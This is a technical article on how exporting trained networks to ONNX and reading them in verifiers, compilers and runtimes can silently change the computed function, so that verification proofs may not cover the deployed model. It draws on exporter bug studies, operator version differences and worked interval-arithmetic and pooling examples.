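# Model translation through ONNX as a source of error in neural network verification

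## What does a neural network verifier read, and what is its verdict about?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as its users require. A program called a verifier takes a network and a property, such as that small changes to a certain photograph never change its label, and looks for a proof that the property holds for every input in a given region, including inputs nobody has tested. The verifier usually builds its internal copy of the network from a file in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, which another program has converted from the trained network. The product that uses the network runs yet another version. Any of these translations can change what the network computes, so the proof may be about a different network from the one in use.

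### Networks and properties

A trained network is a function f that takes a fixed number of numerical inputs (pixel values, sensor readings) and returns a fixed number of numerical outputs, often one score per possible answer. Most networks compute in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has fixed the weights and biases, the network is an ordinary but very large formula.

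Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) define the verification problem in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* using a precondition, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. The verifier must prove that f(x) satisfies the postcondition for every x that satisfies the precondition, or produce a counterexample. The verdict describes the search for a counterexample, so a proved property is "UNSAT" (no counterexample exists) and a violated one is "SAT", the reverse of what a newcomer would expect.

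The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, comes from aircraft collision avoidance. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes a network that takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder and picks one of five advisories. One of the benchmark's properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Testing can refute such a property by finding one input that violates it, but can't prove it, because the property covers far more inputs than anyone could run.

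### A small proof, worked through

An example network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2 + 1. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the property to verify is y > 0.25.

The simplest proof method, interval arithmetic, passes the whole region through the network at once and keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the rule for a weighted sum. The sum's lower bound uses each input's lower bound where its weight is positive and its upper bound where its weight is negative; the sum's upper bound uses the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. The method takes little computation, about two operations for each one in the network according to *Neural Network Verification with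 PyRAT* (2024), which describes a French verifier.

| Quantity | x1 from 0 to 1 | x1 from 0 to 0.5 | x1 from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| y | [0, 3] | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 3] |

The first attempt fails because the lower bound for y on the whole square is 0. The property is still true, because x2 is never negative here, so h1 is never smaller than h2 and y never drops below 1. The interval calculation gave too low a bound because it combined the smallest h1, which occurs at (0, 0), with the largest h2, which occurs at (1, 0), even though no single input gives both. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) treats this loss of precision as a tradeoff for the method's efficiency.

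Splitting the region at x1 = 0.5 fixes the proof. In each half y is at least 0.5, and the halves cover the square, so y > 0.25 everywhere. The proof clears the requirement by a margin of 0.25. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals and split regions far more cleverly, but they follow the same pattern. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools of 2026 still combine bound propagation with this kind of splitting, now on graphics processors.

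Suppose the program that prepares the network for the product drops the final "+ 1". The new network has the same input and output format and runs without errors, but it returns 0 at (1, 0) and violates the property on about 13% of the square. The proof above is still correct, but it applies to the original network, not the one in the product.

### What an ONNX file contains

The toy network's ONNX file mainly consists of a graph with one input, a tensor (an array of numbers) of shape 1×2, and four nodes in order: MatMul, Relu, MatMul and Add. Each node calls one operator, one of the node types that ONNX defines, and lists its inputs and outputs by name. The seven weights and biases are stored in three initializers, which are named constant tensors. The first holds four numbers for the first multiplication, the second holds two for the second multiplication, and the third holds the 1 used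 by the Add node. Every tensor has an element type, such as 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integer. Some nodes also have attributes, which are constants that set details such as how far a pooling window moves at each step.

The ONNX specification wraps the graph in metadata. The most important field here is the declared opset, a numbered version of the operator definitions. A program that reads the file must support all the operators in that opset or reject the model. The file may also name the tool that produced it. Large weights may be stored in a separate file, with an optional checksum, so the .onnx file alone does not always determine the network.

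The specification also requires that the graph contain no cycles, that each node come after any nodes whose outputs it uses, and that no two node outputs share a name. These structural rules only catch malformed files. If we deleted the Add node from the toy graph and made the second MatMul produce the output, the file would still be valid ONNX, but it would represent a different function.

ONNX also does not specify how a program should carry out the computation, so an implementation may interpret the graph, translate it into machine code or build it into hardware. The operators are described only in prose and have no formal semantics, so two careful implementers can disagree about what the same file computes.

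Verification researchers settled on ONNX for practical reasons. The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, was a friendly event with little standardisation, and its eight teams ran their tools on their own machines. In 2021 the organisers adopted ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties so that any tool could read any problem. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) also expresses the hope that a common format would make the tools easier for industry to use. The 2026 competition still used ONNX for all 553 of its networks, across 3,618 problems.

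There is also a more principled argument for using ONNX. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the property is kept in a separate file so that verifiers can work directly on the executable model that will be deployed, instead of on a re-encoding of it. This is a good reason to prefer ONNX to a format used only by the verification community, but it holds only if the verifier and the product both compute exactly what the file describes.

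### Four functions where the proof needs one

Developers usually train a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and an exporter translates it into ONNX. Often somebody then applies graph rewrites, which should change the graph without changing the function it computes, for example by merging two operators into one. The verifier loads the result and builds its own representation, the verifier's copy. A compiler or runtime also turns the same ONNX file, or a separate export of the same model, into the deployed build that runs in the product.

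Four functions result, and they deserve separate names:

- f_T is the function that the trained model computes in its framework.
- f_O is the function that the ONNX file describes.
- f_V is the function that the verifier's copy represents, often in exact real-number arithmetic.
- f_D is the function that the deployed build computes on its actual hardware.

The proof concerns f_V, but the safety claim that a manufacturer wants to present to a regulator concerns f_D. Inferring the claim from the proof requires an extra premise, that f_D agrees with f_V throughout the region or comes close enough that the property still holds. Cordeiro and colleagues call this missing link the implementation gap, and observe that most publications in the field assume that a guarantee about the ONNX version extends to the original network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) goes further and treats verifying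 the theoretical model and verifying the deployed network as different problems.

The effect of a translation error depends heavily on where on the path it occurs. Suppose the exporter loses the "+ 1" of the toy network, and both the verifier and the product use the exported file. Then f_O, f_V and f_D are all the same wrong function. The verifier finds the counterexample at (1, 0), which is valid for the product but not for the trained model. If the exporter had instead turned the 1 into a 2, the verifier would prove the property, and the proof would also be valid for the product. However, the developers' accuracy figures, which they measured on f_T, would no longer apply to the product.

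False assurance requires an error after the paths to f_D and f_V split. The compiler may drop the constant when producing f_D, or the verifier's loader may insert one when producing f_V. If the product comes from a separate export, the paths split at the trained model, so any exporter error can also cause false assurance. Rewrites applied only to the verifier's input can cause it too. Roy and colleagues describe one such rewrite. The first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, so people with a property about several networks merged them into one ONNX model and verified that file, which no product runs.

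A counterexample is also easier to check against the ONNX file than a proof is. In the 2026 competition, the organisers re-ran the submitted counterexamples in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a program that executes ONNX models. If a verifier's loader had dropped the "+ 1", the verifier would report (1, 0) as a violation, and the re-run would reveal the mistake by returning y = 1. A loader error in the opposite direction produces a proof, which has no single input to re-run. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs of UNSAT verdicts as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would help detect translation errors only if the checker took its network from the ONNX file and not from the verifier.

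### Loud failures, silent failures and bad proofs

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) sorts ONNX exporter failures by symptom. Two of its categories are useful along the whole translation path: a crash, where the conversion stops with an error, and a "wrong model", which is syntactically valid but semantically incorrect.

A crash is a loud failure, and so is a refusal. Agate, a verifier that entered the 2026 competition at an early stage of development, could not process operators whose output shape depends on the input. Such a gap costs time and may keep a network from being verified at all, but it yields no false verdict. (It can do harm indirectly, if engineers rewrite the network by hand until the tool accepts it.)

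Translation failures are dangerous when they silently produce the wrong model, because every later step still runs normally. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) trace many of these errors to mundane causes, such as a padding convention, the order of a tensor's dimensions, or a layer left in training mode. They note that a robustness certificate for a network with the wrong padding is still a certificate, but it applies to a computation that nobody intended.

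A verifier can also load a network correctly and then reason about it incorrectly. This is a software bug rather than a translation error, though the two look alike from the outside. Researchers test for such bugs using problems whose answers they already know. One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas, half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable, as ReLU networks. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks that are robust by construction, and found an implementation bug and several numerical tolerance problems in popular verifiers.

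In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with hidden counterexamples, 206 in all, that standard search methods miss. Any verifier that reports a proof on one of these problems is wrong. The 2023 version of the verifier Marabou did so on 19 of 20 problems with vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou's developers suspected its link to Gurobi, an external optimisation solver, but nobody has established the cause. If they are right, Marabou loaded the networks correctly and the error arose when it reasoned about them.

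Another of their discoveries involves a network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small window of values with its mean. When set to split on the network's activations, two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each reported proofs for all nine problems with planted counterexamples. Both compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. In this network it did not. It seems more natural to call this a silent translation failure than a bug in the bound computation, since the library ignored an attribute of the model and in effect computed bounds for a different network. The developers have since fixed it. PyRAT and Marabou reported no proofs on those nine problems, so a comparison with either would have revealed a discrepancy, but comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have.

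## What can go wrong when a trained model is exported to ONNX?

A PyTorch model is Python code that may contain loops, if-statements and calls to other libraries, but an ONNX file holds only a graph of operators and its constants. To convert one to the other, the exporter must determine which operations the code performs, choose ONNX operators that do the same, and write them to a file. Each step can lose part of the function f_T that the developers trained.

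### Five stages of an export

Jajal and colleagues derived a common five-stage design from the exporters for PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet. They also reviewed 200 bug reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow exporters and noted the stage at which each fault arose.

| Stage | What the exporter does | Faults, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Captures the model as a graph, if necessary by running it | 11 |
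| Node conversion | Replaces each framework operation with ONNX operators | 148 |
| Optimisation | Merges operators and removes unused ones | 19 |
| Serialisation | Writes the graph and weights to a file | 1 |
| Validation | Checks the file's form and sometimes its outputs | 3 |

In the other 18 reports they could not tell where the fault lay.

An exporter sometimes has to convert one PyTorch function into several ONNX nodes. For example, torch.max, applied to the rows of a matrix, returns both the largest value in each row and its position. ONNX's ReduceMax operator returns only the values, so the exporter adds a second node, ArgMax, which reads the same input and returns the positions. For a matrix with rows (2, 5) and (1, 7), ReduceMax gives 5 and 7, and ArgMax gives position 1 for both rows, counting from 0. Each node has its own setting for whether to search rows or columns. If an exporter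 set only ArgMax wrongly, that node would search the columns and return 0 and 1. This output has the right shape, so later nodes would run without crashing. On a matrix with two rows and three columns, the same mistake would return three numbers where the next node requires two, and somebody would probably notice.

According to PyTorch's *TorchScript-based ONNX Exporter*, the older exporter converts each PyTorch operation to ONNX with a short Python function. The export stops with an error if an operation has no such function, but if the function is slightly wrong, the export succeeds and the same mistake enters every exported model that meets the same conditions.

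According to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), the exporter has optimised models by default since version 2.7, so a newly exported file may already contain graph rewrites that are easy to overlook.

### Branches and values that freeze during capture

PyTorch has no graph to export until the model runs, so its older exporter uses tracing, which runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. The recording contains only the branch of each if-statement that the input took, and each loop is unrolled as many times as it ran. Values held in ordinary Python or NumPy variables become constants.

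Suppose the developers of the toy network in the previous section add a Python rule that returns 0 if x1 exceeds 0.9. They export the model with the example input (0.5, 0.5), for which it returns 2. The export succeeds, perhaps with a warning, but the example input doesn't trigger the rule, so the ONNX file contains only the original four nodes. A verifier then proves y > 0.25 on the whole square. The proof is correct for the file, but the trained model violates the property on a tenth of the square. Running both versions on the example input doesn't reveal the difference, because both return 2.

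The current exporter handles this case much better. It captures the graph with torch.export, which passes stand-ins for tensors through the code. The stand-ins have shapes but no data, so the exporter can't determine whether x1 exceeds 0.9, and it stops with an error. *torch.export Tutorial* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the error on a similar model and fixes it with torch.cond, which puts both branches into the graph. PyTorch made this exporter the default in version 2.9 and warned in the release notes that the change might expose capture errors that had gone unseen. Some older ONNX files may well contain such errors.

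torch.export still freezes a good deal by design. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* separates dynamic values, which can change from run to run, from static values, which become constants. The contents of tensors are dynamic. Python numbers, strings and true/false flags are static, and so are the shapes of input tensors unless the user declares otherwise. In the manual's example, a model computes x + (y + 7), the user exports it with the plain number 3 for y, and the resulting graph computes x + 10.

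Shapes frozen during export do little harm in verification, where a property usually concerns one input of known size, but frozen numbers can do more. For example, if a model reads a detection threshold from a configuration file, the exporter writes the threshold's current value into the network, and later edits to the file do not change the ONNX version.

The capture mode also affects which values are silently frozen into the graph. Strict mode analyses the Python code without running it and rejects code it can't analyse. Non-strict mode runs the code in the normal interpreter and records only the tensor operations, so the results of other calculations can be stored as constants. Wen and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that adds the result of Python's id function (in practice a memory address) to its input. Strict mode rejects the model, while non-strict mode writes the number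 139717771747696 into the graph. A practical network would not use id this way, but a random number drawn from Python's own library would also be frozen. The ONNX exporter tries non-strict mode first.

The older exporter also silently removes any output that is a text string, and it flattens named outputs into a sequence without names. Anyone who writes a property about "the second output" has to know which of the model's original outputs that is.

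### Dropout and batch normalisation in training mode

Two common layers behave differently in training and in use. During training, dropout sets each value to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p), which discourages the network from relying on a few units. In use it does nothing. Batch normalisation computes

γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are trained constants and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the current batch of inputs. In use, they are fixed averages that the layer accumulated during training.

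Batch normalization can give very different outputs in training mode and inference mode. For example, a unit with a stored mean of 2, a stored variance of 4, γ = 1 and β = 0 maps the value 4 to (4 − 2)/2 = 1 in inference mode, ignoring ε. In training mode, the result depends on the other values in the batch. If the only other value is 6, the batch mean is 5 and the variance is 1, so 4 becomes −1.

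If somebody exports the model in training mode, the ONNX file can keep the training behaviour of dropout and batch normalisation. Dropout then makes the output random, and batch normalisation makes it depend on the other inputs in the batch, so the file no longer defines one output for each input. A property such as "the label never changes in this region" has no clear meaning for such a file. A verifier might also ignore the training setting and treat dropout as inactive, so f_V would differ from f_O.

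The older exporter switched the model to evaluation mode during export unless the user asked otherwise. PyTorch has since deprecated the option that controlled this, and PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025) tells users to set the mode themselves before exporting. The mode is a true/false flag, so torch.export treats it as static and fixes its value at export. Forgetting to call model.eval() can now change the exported function.

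### Checks in the current exporter

ONNX's checker only tests whether a file is well formed. PyTorch's exporter has a more useful option called verify, off by default, which checks the exported model by running it in ONNX Runtime.

PyTorch provides two functions for checking an export. The function in PyTorch's *torch.onnx.verification* (2025) reports the largest absolute and relative difference for each output. It can do the same for intermediate values, which helps to find the node where the exported model diverges from the original, but the user must decide how large a difference is acceptable. A function in PyTorch's *torch.onnx.testing* (2025) takes a tolerance and raises an error if the outputs differ by more than that. It reuses the example inputs from the export unless the user supplies others.

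Both functions compare the ONNX file with the program that torch.export captured, not with the original Python model. If the capture froze a number or a training flag, the file and the captured program contain the same mistake, so the comparison doesn't detect it. The functions therefore test node conversion and optimisation, where most of the reported faults lie, but can't reveal a fault in loading. To test loading as well, an engineer has to compare the ONNX file with the original model, running both on inputs other than the example, with the original in evaluation mode.

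The tolerance can also hide errors. PyTorch's older checking tool has a setting that allows a chosen share of the output values to differ. One of PyTorch's tests, in Debian's *test_verification.py*, sets this share to 30% and compares two four-value outputs that differ only in the last value, which is 4 in one and 1 in the other. The comparison passes because only 25% of the values differ.

The current exporter labels every ONNX node with the PyTorch operation and, where possible, the line of source code that produced it. These labels give engineers some help when an export goes wrong.

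### What 92 engineers and 200 bug reports showed

The most thorough study of exporter faults is still that of Jajal and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. They first surveyed users of Hugging Face, a public repository of trained models. About 2,200 people received the survey and 92 gave valid responses, so the results may not represent engineers in general. About 42% of respondents used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems, 32 said they commonly had them. Of those 32, 19 mentioned crashes and 19 mentioned performance differences between the original and the converted model. Sixteen respondents explained how they dealt with problems, and only five of them tested the conversion by running it.

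Of the 54 people who used conversion tools, 37 used them to deploy models, so an exporter fault can reach a product as well as a verifier.

For the bug reports, the researchers sampled 100 closed issues from each of the two exporters, choosing only issues that led to a code change. Of the 200 faults, 112 (56%) caused crashes and 65 (33%) produced wrong models. Crashes came mostly from incompatible software versions and from type problems, such as a tensor of integers where an operator expects floating-point numbers. Type problems also caused 30 of the 65 wrong models, while errors in the exporter's algorithms caused 13 and incorrect tensor shapes caused 11.

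The 33% is a share of reported faults, not of exports. Users almost always notice a crash, but they notice a wrong model only if they compare outputs or see something odd. Wrong models therefore probably make up a larger share of all faults than of reported ones.

Algorithmic errors were more common in the TensorFlow exporter (18) than in the PyTorch exporter (six). Most of the TensorFlow errors involved optimisation, including an incorrect reshape and incorrect constant folding, while most of the PyTorch errors involved tracing. Jajal and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because PyTorch's own engineers maintain its exporter, whereas the ONNX team maintains TensorFlow's and may understand the framework less well.

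New opsets were another possible cause of faults. By 2023 ONNX had published 18 of them, with 149 additions and 217 updates to its operators, and some engineers in the survey coped with problems by switching versions. If changes to the format caused the faults, larger releases should have led to more bug reports. The correlation between release size and bug reports was weak (0.34), and the researchers concluded that faults arrive at a fairly steady rate whatever the size of the release. This evidence is thin, though, because they dropped the first and last releases and merged six early ones, which left about 11 data points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with no relationship or with quite a strong one. They also had to guess the ONNX version from the date of each report.

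### Conversion tests on real and synthetic models

Bug reports don't show how often exports go wrong, so Jajal and colleagues also ran exports. They used 1,761 Hugging Face models that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and 3,544 synthetic networks of 15 to 100 nodes generated with NNSmith, a tool that assembles random but valid models. Whenever an export succeeded and ONNX Runtime could load the file, they compared the exported model's outputs with the original's, using the example inputs that came with each real model and 100 random inputs for each synthetic one.

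| Outcome | Real, TensorFlow | Real, PyTorch | Synthetic, TensorFlow | Synthetic, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | 1,761 | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,724 |
| Hugging Face's own wrapper failed | 456 | 342 | n/a | n/a |
| Exporter failed | 65 | 20 | 800 | 2 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 19 | 27 | 757 | 741 |
| Ran, outputs differed | 9 | 11 | 220 | 100 |
| Ran, outputs agreed | 1,212 | 1,361 | 43 | 881 |

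The study summarises these results as mismatches in 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 synthetic ones (9%). The first denominator doesn't match the table, where 2,593 real conversions ran, but the rate is about 1% either way. The 9% is more misleading, because only 1,244 of the synthetic models loaded and produced outputs to compare. About a quarter of those gave different outputs, but the rate varied widely by exporter. Among models that ran, it was 84% for TensorFlow and 10% for PyTorch.

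A mismatch here means that at least one output value differed by 10⁻⁷ or more. This threshold is very strict, and NNSmith's own tolerance is 10,000 times looser. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so any output of 1 or more has to match exactly. Two correct programs can fail that test by adding the same numbers in a different order, so some of the 320 mismatches may be harmless rounding.

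The 99% pass rate among the real models is therefore surprising. The published description mentions only the absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁷. That figure comes from PyTorch, but PyTorch's *VerificationOptions* pairs it with a relative tolerance of 0.001, which would allow an output of 10 to be off by about 0.01. If the experiment used both tolerances, the mismatches were far larger than the stated rule implies and harder to attribute to rounding.

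The tests could also miss errors. A model with a frozen branch passes if all the test inputs take the recorded branch, which is especially likely when they resemble the input used for the export.

### Why sequences of operators mattered

Jajal and colleagues then looked for what the mismatched synthetic models had in common. Individual operators did not explain the failures. For the PyTorch exporter, mismatched models used 58 different ONNX operators and correct ones used 59, with almost complete overlap. They then listed the paths through each graph and reduced them to sequences of three to five operators. Of the 320 mismatched models, 312 contained at least one sequence that also appeared in another mismatched model but in no correct one.

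Faults that depend on context could explain this. An exporter may translate an operator correctly for one data type or tensor shape but not for another, and the preceding operators determine which type and shape the operator receives. Optimisation also acts on groups of neighbouring nodes. A less worrying possibility is that some sequences only magnify rounding differences until they exceed 10⁻⁷.

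The evidence is stronger for PyTorch than for TensorFlow. Only 43 synthetic TensorFlow models were converted correctly, so a sequence could easily be absent from all of them by chance. PyTorch had 881 correct models, and 96 of its 100 mismatched models still contained a sequence found in none of the correct ones. However, only one of PyTorch's 131 suspicious sequences occurred in more than three models, and the researchers did not test the sequences in isolation. The results support testing unusual combinations of operators, but they don't show which combinations to avoid.

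Some models also fail to export even though others with the same architecture succeed. Among TensorFlow versions of T5, a language model, 183 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) exported correctly, 56 failed in the exporter, and 65 failed in Hugging Face's wrapper. The researchers could not find the cause. A successful export of one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that another will export correctly.

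### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on PyTorch's current exporter. The closest recent result supports the low error rate for well-known models. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for several runtimes, in 34 combinations at full 32-bit precision. About 20 of these went through ONNX. All 34 gave the same top answer as PyTorch on every test input (7,854 images for the image classifiers and 1,938 sentences for the text classifier). Conversions to 8-bit integers often did not. The largest difference in a raw output score among the 34 was 0.0045, which is 45,000 times the limit that Jajal and colleagues applied. By their rule, at least one of these conversions would count as wrong even though its top answers all matched PyTorch's.

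Studies of related tools suggest that silent errors are a minority of reported faults but not rare. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) counts 132 bugs in the model converters of programs that run large language models. In 83% of cases, the converter produced no file. The other 22 bugs produced incorrect files, eight of them without any warning. Liu (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied torch.compile, which shares components with torch.export. Incorrect outputs made up 19.2% of torch.compile's high-priority issues, almost as many as crashes. Liu also built a testing tool that found 23 new bugs of this kind, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed or fixed. Neither study covers ONNX exporters, and both depend partly on what users noticed and reported.

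### Small networks with unusual graphs

Neither the 1% rate for real models nor PyTorch's 10% rate for synthetic ones is a good estimate for a network that somebody wants to verify. The real models came from 112 architectures, many of them popular, which exporter developers have good reason to test. The synthetic models, which NNSmith generated, are closer in size to many verification benchmarks, but they combine operators at random in ways an engineer would not.

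Much of the risk of an export error depends on the network. The ACAS Xu networks are plain stacks of weighted sums and ReLUs, which are about the easiest kind of network to export. The benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks is less typical, as are the merged models built to express properties of several networks at once. A certified component might also include unit conversions, limits on its outputs or a hand-written layer. Such graphs are more likely to contain sequences of operations that exporter developers never tried. Jajal and colleagues found only 37 sequences that the mismatched models shared with models in the exporters' test suites.

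Engineers may also be tempted to rewrite a model when an exporter does not support one of its operations. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) describes two attempts to move models onto a small on-board computer. One model used a triangular solve, which the chosen ONNX exporter did not support. The experimenters stopped there rather than replace the layers that used it, because they would no longer have been testing the same model. In the other model, they rewrote an unsupported attention call by hand. The rewritten and exported versions both made the same choices as the original on ten test questions, though with slightly different probabilities. Ten matching choices are reasonable evidence for a pilot study, but applying a proof about the rewritten model to the original would require much more evidence that the two behave the same way.

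Small networks take little compute to run, so an engineer can compare the original and exported versions on millions of inputs from the region in the property. The graph may even be small enough to read in full. If a frozen branch affects 0.1% of the region, 100 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time, while 10,000 will almost certainly find it. For a rarer branch, it is better to read the Python code and choose inputs on both sides of every condition.

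## Does ONNX say exactly what each operator computes?

An exporter can use the right operators and still produce a file that two programs interpret differently. The developers of each verifier, compiler and runtime wrote their own code for each operator from ONNX's documentation. The documentation generally identifies a mathematical function for each operator, but it omits some details and does not specify the exact numbers that a computer should return. The function behind an operator's name also sometimes changes between opsets.

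### What an operator definition contains

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and many classifiers end with it. ONNX defines its *Softmax* operator with a short English description, a formula, lists of inputs, attributes and permitted number types, and some Python examples with expected outputs. The operator divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials along the tensor dimension selected by the `axis` attribute.

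One of the examples uses the scores 10,000, 10,001, 10,002 and 10,003. The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and exp(x) exceeds it once x reaches about 89. A program that followed the formula literally would therefore divide infinity by infinity and return NaN ("not a number"). The expected outputs are 0.032, 0.087, 0.237 and 0.644, which programs can obtain by first subtracting the largest score from every score. This leaves the exact quotient unchanged. The formula is correct for real numbers, but implementers have to infer from an example that they shouldn't code it as written.

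English definitions can also contradict themselves. The same page requires the tensor to have at least as many dimensions as the value of axis, but limits axis to one less than the number of dimensions. An axis of 2 on a two-dimensional tensor satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. The second, stricter rule is obviously the intended one, and the mistake probably does no harm, but a proof checker can't find such mistakes in English text.

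ONNX defines some operators, which it calls functions, more formally by including an equivalent graph of other operators. Version 13 of Softmax is an example. The graph fixes the structure of the calculation, but the remaining details depend on the definitions of the simpler operators, such as Exp. A runtime may also use its own faster code instead of the graph.

ONNX also provides a Python reference implementation, which engineers can run to see what it returns for a disputed input. According to ONNX's security assurance case, this implementation is not yet safe for production use on untrusted inputs.

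### Operators that changed between opsets

ONNX's rules forbid later opsets from changing the meaning of a stable operator. In practice, when the maintainers want different behaviour, they publish a new version of the operator under the same name. The opset declared in a file determines which version applies.

Softmax has three versions, numbered 1, 11 and 13 after the opsets that introduced them. In version 11, axis is 1 by default, and the operator flattens that dimension and all later ones into a single list before normalising. Version 13 normalises over the last dimension by default and flattens nothing. For a 1×2×2 tensor of zeros, version 11 normalises all four values together and returns 0.25 for each, while version 13 normalises two pairs and returns 0.5 for each. The property "every output is at most 0.3" therefore holds only under version 11, although the output has the same shape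 in both.

Versions 11 and 13 give the same result whenever softmax runs over the last dimension only, as in a classifier that returns one row of scores per image. On tensors with more dimensions, setting axis explicitly doesn't always remove the difference. For example, with axis set to 1 on a three-dimensional tensor, version 11 still flattens the last two dimensions, while version 13 does not.

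A bug report for Apache TVM, a compiler that turns ONNX models into machine code, describes this mistake. TVM had code only for version 13 and applied it to every file. On a random 2×3×4 tensor in an opset 11 model, its outputs, which range from 0 to 1, differed from ONNX Runtime's by up to about 0.47, and it gave no warning. ONNX Runtime's developers fixed a similar fault in their code for WebNN, an interface for running networks in web browsers. The summary in ONNX Runtime's *Correct behavior of Softmax < opset 13* wrongly includes the dimension just before `axis` in both of the flattened groups, although ONNX's definition includes it in only one.

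The Squeeze operator removes dimensions of size 1. Before opset 13, the file listed the dimensions to remove in an attribute, and since then it has supplied them as a second input. TVM read only the second input, so with older files it removed every dimension of size 1. A 1×1×5 tensor that should have become 1×5 could instead become a plain list of five numbers. OmarAzizi proposed a fix in *Preserve ONNX Squeeze axes attribute for opset < 13* and noted that the missing dimensions broke later nodes such as Transpose. These failures make the Squeeze fault much easier to notice than the Softmax one.

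A reader can also ignore an attribute that selects between two formulas. Gelu is a smooth alternative to ReLU, and since opset 20 an ONNX file has been able to request either its exact formula,

0.5x(1 + erf(x/√2)),

or an approximation,

0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))).

huenwei-arch, a TVM user, reported that TVM always used the exact formula. At x = 1 the two give 0.84134 and 0.84119. Many comparison tests would accept a difference that small, and it could change a verdict only if the margin were very thin or later layers amplified it.

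ONNX's documentation is clear in all three cases, so better definitions alone would not have prevented these faults. A tool that reads ONNX files needs separate, tested code for each version that differs. An engineer checking whether a tool handles a model correctly should therefore test it on files with the same opset and attributes as that model.

### A max-pooling layer with two possible results

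The same layer setting can also mean different things in different training frameworks. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) compares max pooling in Keras and PyTorch. Max pooling slides a window over an image and keeps the largest value in the window at each position. Padding adds a border so that the window fits. For max pooling, the border holds the smallest possible number so that it is never selected as the maximum.

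Keras offers a padding option called "same", which adds just enough border for the window to cover the whole image. PyTorch instead takes a number and adds that many rows and columns on every side. The difference is easy to see with a 2×2 window that moves two steps at a time over this 3×3 image:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

With "same" padding, Keras adds one column on the right and one row at the bottom. With a padding of 1, PyTorch adds a row or column on all four sides, so its first window starts above and to the left of the image. The windows then contain different values:

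| Window | Values in Keras | Keras result | Values in PyTorch | PyTorch result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 3, 6 | 6 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 7, 8 | 8 | 4, 7 | 7 |
| Bottom right | 9 | 9 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 9 |

Keras returns [[5, 6], [8, 9]] and PyTorch returns [[1, 3], [7, 9]]. Both outputs are 2×2, so a program that only checks shapes will accept either.

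Suppose the property to verify is that the first output is at least 4 when every pixel stays within 0.5 of the value shown. Under Keras's padding, the first window contains the pixel near 5, so the output is at least 4.5 and a verifier can prove the property with a margin of 0.5. Under PyTorch's padding, the first output is at most 1.5, so the property fails everywhere in the region. If the verifier's copy used Keras's padding and the deployed build used PyTorch's, the proof would not apply to the deployed build.

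For an image with n rows, Keras's padding gives n/2 rows of output, rounded up, and PyTorch's gives n/2 rounded down, plus 1. These are equal exactly when n is odd, so a shape check would reveal the mistake on a 224×224 image but not on a 7×7 one.

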